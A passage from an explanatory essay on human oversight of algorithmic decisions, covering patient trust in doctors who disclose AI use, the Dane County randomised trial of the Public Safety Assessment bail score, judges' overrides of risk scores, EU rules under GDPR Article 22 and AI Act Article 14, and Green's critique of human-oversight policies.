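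If disclosure is voluntary, doctors who admit to using AI lose trust that those who hide it keep, at least until a patient finds out. Chen and Cui's results suggest that a practice could attract patients by promising not to use AI. Requiring every doctor to disclose AI use would remove the advantage of hiding it, but doctors who avoid AI would still have an advantage over those who use it.

The wording of a disclosure matters, though describing a doctor's use of AI as moderate helped little in Chen and Cui's experiment. Patients seem to respond better when they learn that the doctor decides, that the AI only highlights features in an image, or that the doctor made an assessment first. Information about accuracy may also help, since participants in Longoni and colleagues' experiments preferred an AI that outperformed the human. Reis and colleagues recommend explaining why the doctor uses AI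 and how it benefits the patient, but did not test such an explanation.

A statement about how doctors use AI can reassure patients even if it is false. A hospital could tell patients that its doctors always decide before consulting the AI, while giving those doctors two minutes per scan with the AI's answer already on the screen. Even if the description is true, patients can't learn from it how often the AI is wrong.

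The content of advice may also matter more than its source. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice from a nurse more credible than advice from an AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive had a larger effect on its credibility. A patient who expects antibiotics and hears that rest is enough may doubt the doctor whether or not the doctor consulted AI.

### From written scenarios to consultations

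Nearly all these results come from people who read about a doctor or watched one on a screen. A short description with one sentence about AI makes the AI hard to ignore. Even so, 189 of the 850 people who began the second German experiment failed a question about whether or how the doctor had used AI. Patients in a real consultation have more to think about, such as their symptoms and the doctor's manner, and may notice the AI less.

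The 2024 study by Reis and colleagues included one small test of behaviour. Participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19 percent did so when they thought a doctor wrote the answers, 19 percent when they thought an AI did, and 23 percent when they thought a doctor and an AI wrote them together. These differences could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of the reluctance that people expressed in their ratings. However, saving a link takes little effort, and people may do it out of curiosity about a chatbot without being willing to take a medicine it recommends.

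Patients seem more relaxed about the use of AI when they think about their own doctors. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Many saw it as a sign that the doctor kept up with new technology. Some had known their doctors for years and judged them on that experience. However, participants were only predicting how they would react, and they may have been reluctant to criticise their own doctor in front of a group.

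Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* when they interviewed seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions and seven who develop such systems. The interviewees' trust in a system depended more on the other people involved than on the system's features. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' colleagues and friends. Trusting another person does not necessarily make people wary of AI. The paper cites a study of financial decisions in which people trusted AI too much because they saw it as a higher authority.

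The penalty that Reis and colleagues measured in 2025 is more relevant to a practice looking for new patients than to one treating existing ones. Someone choosing a new family doctor from an advert may have little other information. A patient who has seen the same cardiologist for ten years has plenty, so one sentence about AI should matter less than it did in the experiments.

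## Judges with risk scores and laws that require human oversight

Unlike a patient who distrusts a doctor, a person under arrest can't look for another judge. In many American courts, the judge now reads a pretrial risk score, an algorithm's estimate of how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. The judge is an unusually powerful mediator who can ignore the score. Many laws treat this arrangement as a safeguard against bad algorithms.

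### The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points formula, like Burgess's parole table of 1928. It uses a person's age and criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning of violent crime. A second formula combines these with local policy to recommend either a signature bond, which releases the person without payment on a promise to return to court, or cash bail, which requires a deposit before release.

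In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, which they believe was the first to test how risk scores affect judges' real decisions. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

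*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations for 1,891 people from the first year of the trial. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see the PSA | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
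| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

Seeing the PSA's recommendations raised the judge's rate of agreement with them from 69.9 to 75.5 percent. The judge became a little stricter with people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail and a little more lenient with the others. These changes largely cancelled out, so the overall share of people who got cash bail hardly changed.

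It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. The judge can make a mistake by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Researchers can count the first mistake but not the second, because they never see what a person with cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

Randomisation gets round this problem. Let q be the share of all arrested people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Some of them get one, and researchers can count them. The rest are the unnecessary cash bail cases, so

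error rate = share given a signature bond who offend + (q − share given a signature bond who do not offend)

Cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a Public Safety Assessment (PSA), so q should be the same in both groups, and it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

In Imai and colleagues' published counts, 22.4 percent of the group without the PSA got a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 52.4 percent got one and committed no new crime. With the PSA, the figures were 21.3 and 53.1 percent. The error rate therefore fell by less than 2 points, and by a rough calculation the true change could be anywhere from a 9-point drop to a 6-point rise. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, also found no significant improvement.

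Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the PSA without a judge would have produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail. It recommended cash bail for 36 percent of people, and applying its recommendations automatically to the 948 people in the last column would have required cash from 92 more of them. If an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who reoffends, the judge alone was the better choice. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge, but it is an old model and its results are weak evidence about current ones.

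The PSA's poor results may be partly due to the second formula rather than the scores. Officials chose how much risk should trigger a cash bail recommendation, and a more lenient cut-off might have avoided many of the unnecessary cases.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results of the trial, which assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The PSA had a clearer effect on some high-risk cases. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the court could see the PSA, compared with 58 percent when it could not. But 28 percent of all people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent of the others. The researchers also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

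Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. In Dane County, the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones well, and cash bail seemed to deter very few people, since only about 5 percent would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail. If that share applies to people who scored 5, requiring cash bail from 13 more in every 100 of them would prevent less than one crime. Even a much better score could have left the crime rate almost unchanged, so the final result is weak evidence about how well judges use scores.

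The design may also have hidden some of the PSA's influence, because the same judge decided cases with and without it and could have applied lessons from one kind to the other. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that trials of this type can mislead when people's behaviour changes as they get used to an algorithm. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with this. Imai's team looked for such carry-over and found none, but their test may have been too weak to detect it.

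Judges seem to change their habits when they are given risk scores, at least briefly. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

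### Which recommendations judges reject, and for whom

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release a defendant and 54 percent of recommendations to detain one, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They had information the algorithm lacked, such as details of the current charge and the defendant's mental health. Even so, 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

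The apparent contradiction with Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA alone, comes from how the two comparisons treat strictness. Angelova and colleagues looked at whether judges simply accepted a different level of risk from the one built into the recommendations. The Dane County comparison takes the PSA's strictness as given, so a more lenient judge scores better. A judge can be right that a formula is too strict and still be wrong about which defendants it rates incorrectly. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the PSA made the judge better at identifying its mistakes.

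Albright (2023) studied who benefits when judges follow recommendations, using bail cases in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, recommending lenient bail raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that recommendations protect judges, because if someone they release then commits a crime, they can say that the official advice was to release.

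Judges differed in how closely they followed the advice, and lenient recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with the same score received lenient bail. This could happen even if no judge treated the two groups differently. White defendants would gain more if judges who see mostly white defendants followed the lenient recommendations and judges who see mostly Black defendants ignored them. An audit of the formula alone would miss this, because the formula gives the same advice to Black and white defendants with the same score.

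### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent, but even then the organisation must let them ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate directive sets similar limits for criminal law enforcement.

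These rules would hardly apply to a system like Dane County's, where a judge makes every decision. They also give organisations a reason to add a person who approves whatever the algorithm produces. European data protection authorities say that such token involvement doesn't count as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, so involving a bank clerk does not necessarily take the decision outside Article 22.

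Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Such awareness helped only modestly in the flight simulator, so it is unlikely to be enough.

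Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force a few days earlier postponed it. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Duties | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI, and measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Since 2 February 2025 |
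| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules, including Article 14, for areas such as policing, justice, credit and hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The rules cover high-risk systems already on the market before these dates only if their design later changes significantly, although a separate provision applies to systems used by public authorities. The amendment kept a revised form of the duty to support staff's understanding of AI, known as AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A European court that used a permitted risk score today would therefore have to help its judges understand AI, but the score's maker would not yet have to design it for effective oversight.

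### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that such policies can do more harm than good. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other documents he reviewed, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

He begins with these policies' assumption that a person can recognise a bad output and correct it. A government that makes this assumption can use an algorithm it would not trust to decide alone.

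Green then argues that people usually cannot do this. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. He adds that neither explanations nor training reliably solves the problem. The task is also inherently hard. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions. Green mentions a counterexample, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

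If people cannot catch an algorithm's errors, requiring them to oversee it makes it look safe without removing the danger. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a risk score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

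Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The companies behind the technology and the police chief both blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", but had also said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but had not chosen to buy the system.

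Madeleine Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person who had little control over what the system did takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

Albright's explanation for Kentucky is the opposite, that the recommendation shields the judge from blame. Both accounts can be true, because a judge can cite advice that the court system officially endorses, while a detective whose chief defends the software has nobody else to blame. In both cases, the people who chose the algorithm may escape scrutiny.

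Green would keep people involved, but agencies would have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that staff can oversee it. They would test this first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Dane County's trial supplied much of the evidence Green asks for, but only after real defendants had faced decisions based on the PSA.

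### Experiments on civil servants and on people working with AI

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested two ways public officials might fail as overseers: automation bias and selective adherence. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and only the third used civil servants.

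Participants in all three experiments followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice from either source more when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants in the third experiment did not. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

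These experiments support Green less than one might expect, because they provide no evidence that officials defer to machines in particular, and the officials did not follow advice selectively. But officials who follow an algorithm no more than they follow an expert may still miss its errors. Selective adherence would also be a serious problem for oversight if it returned as memories of the scandal faded. An official who questions a fraud warning about one family but accepts the same warning about another makes the system less fair, even if they override its warnings often enough to look independent.

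The review of 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite bears more directly on Green's claim. In that review, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

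This fits Green's point that staff struggle to judge a system that predicts better than they do. It also creates a dilemma for oversight rules, because overseers help most when the algorithm is worse than they are, and an agency has little reason to use such an algorithm. However, the meta-analysis measures average performance, while lawmakers may want to prevent rare disasters. A doctor who slightly lowers an AI's average accuracy but stops one fatal dose in 10,000 may be worth having, and few of these experiments could detect that benefit.

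The evidence from Dane County suggests another limit to Green's argument. He cites studies from other American courts in which judges often overrode recommendations to release people. The Dane County judge erred, if at all, mostly on the side of leniency. The judge spared many people unnecessary cash bail despite not being good at telling which recommendations were wrong. People may therefore be able to correct a general fault in an algorithm, such as excessive strictness, even if they cannot find its individual mistakes. Once somebody has noticed the fault, changing the cut-off would correct it more easily and for every defendant.

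### Contesting a decision

Defenders of human oversight can accept all of this evidence and still want a judge to decide. A defendant can tell a judge that the missed court date on their record belongs to someone with the same name, or that they missed it because they were in hospital. The judge only has to listen and have the power to change the decision, and doesn't need to discover the error or understand the formula. The judge can also be required to give reasons, which a higher court can review. Green agrees that decisions about individuals need human judgement when they involve ethics and context.

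He objects that the right to ask for a human puts the burden on people who have already been harmed. Many of them do not know that an algorithm was involved or cannot afford to challenge it, and a correction may come too late, such as after someone has spent three weeks in jail because of a clerical error.

Contesting a score also requires access to it. In Dane County, the prosecution and defence could see the PSA whenever the judge could, and the formula is public, so a defence lawyer could check each input and show the judge exactly where a score had gone wrong. Like the judges in Dane County, Loomis's judge had full discretion, but Loomis could not examine how COMPAS weighed the facts about him because its maker treated the method as a trade secret.
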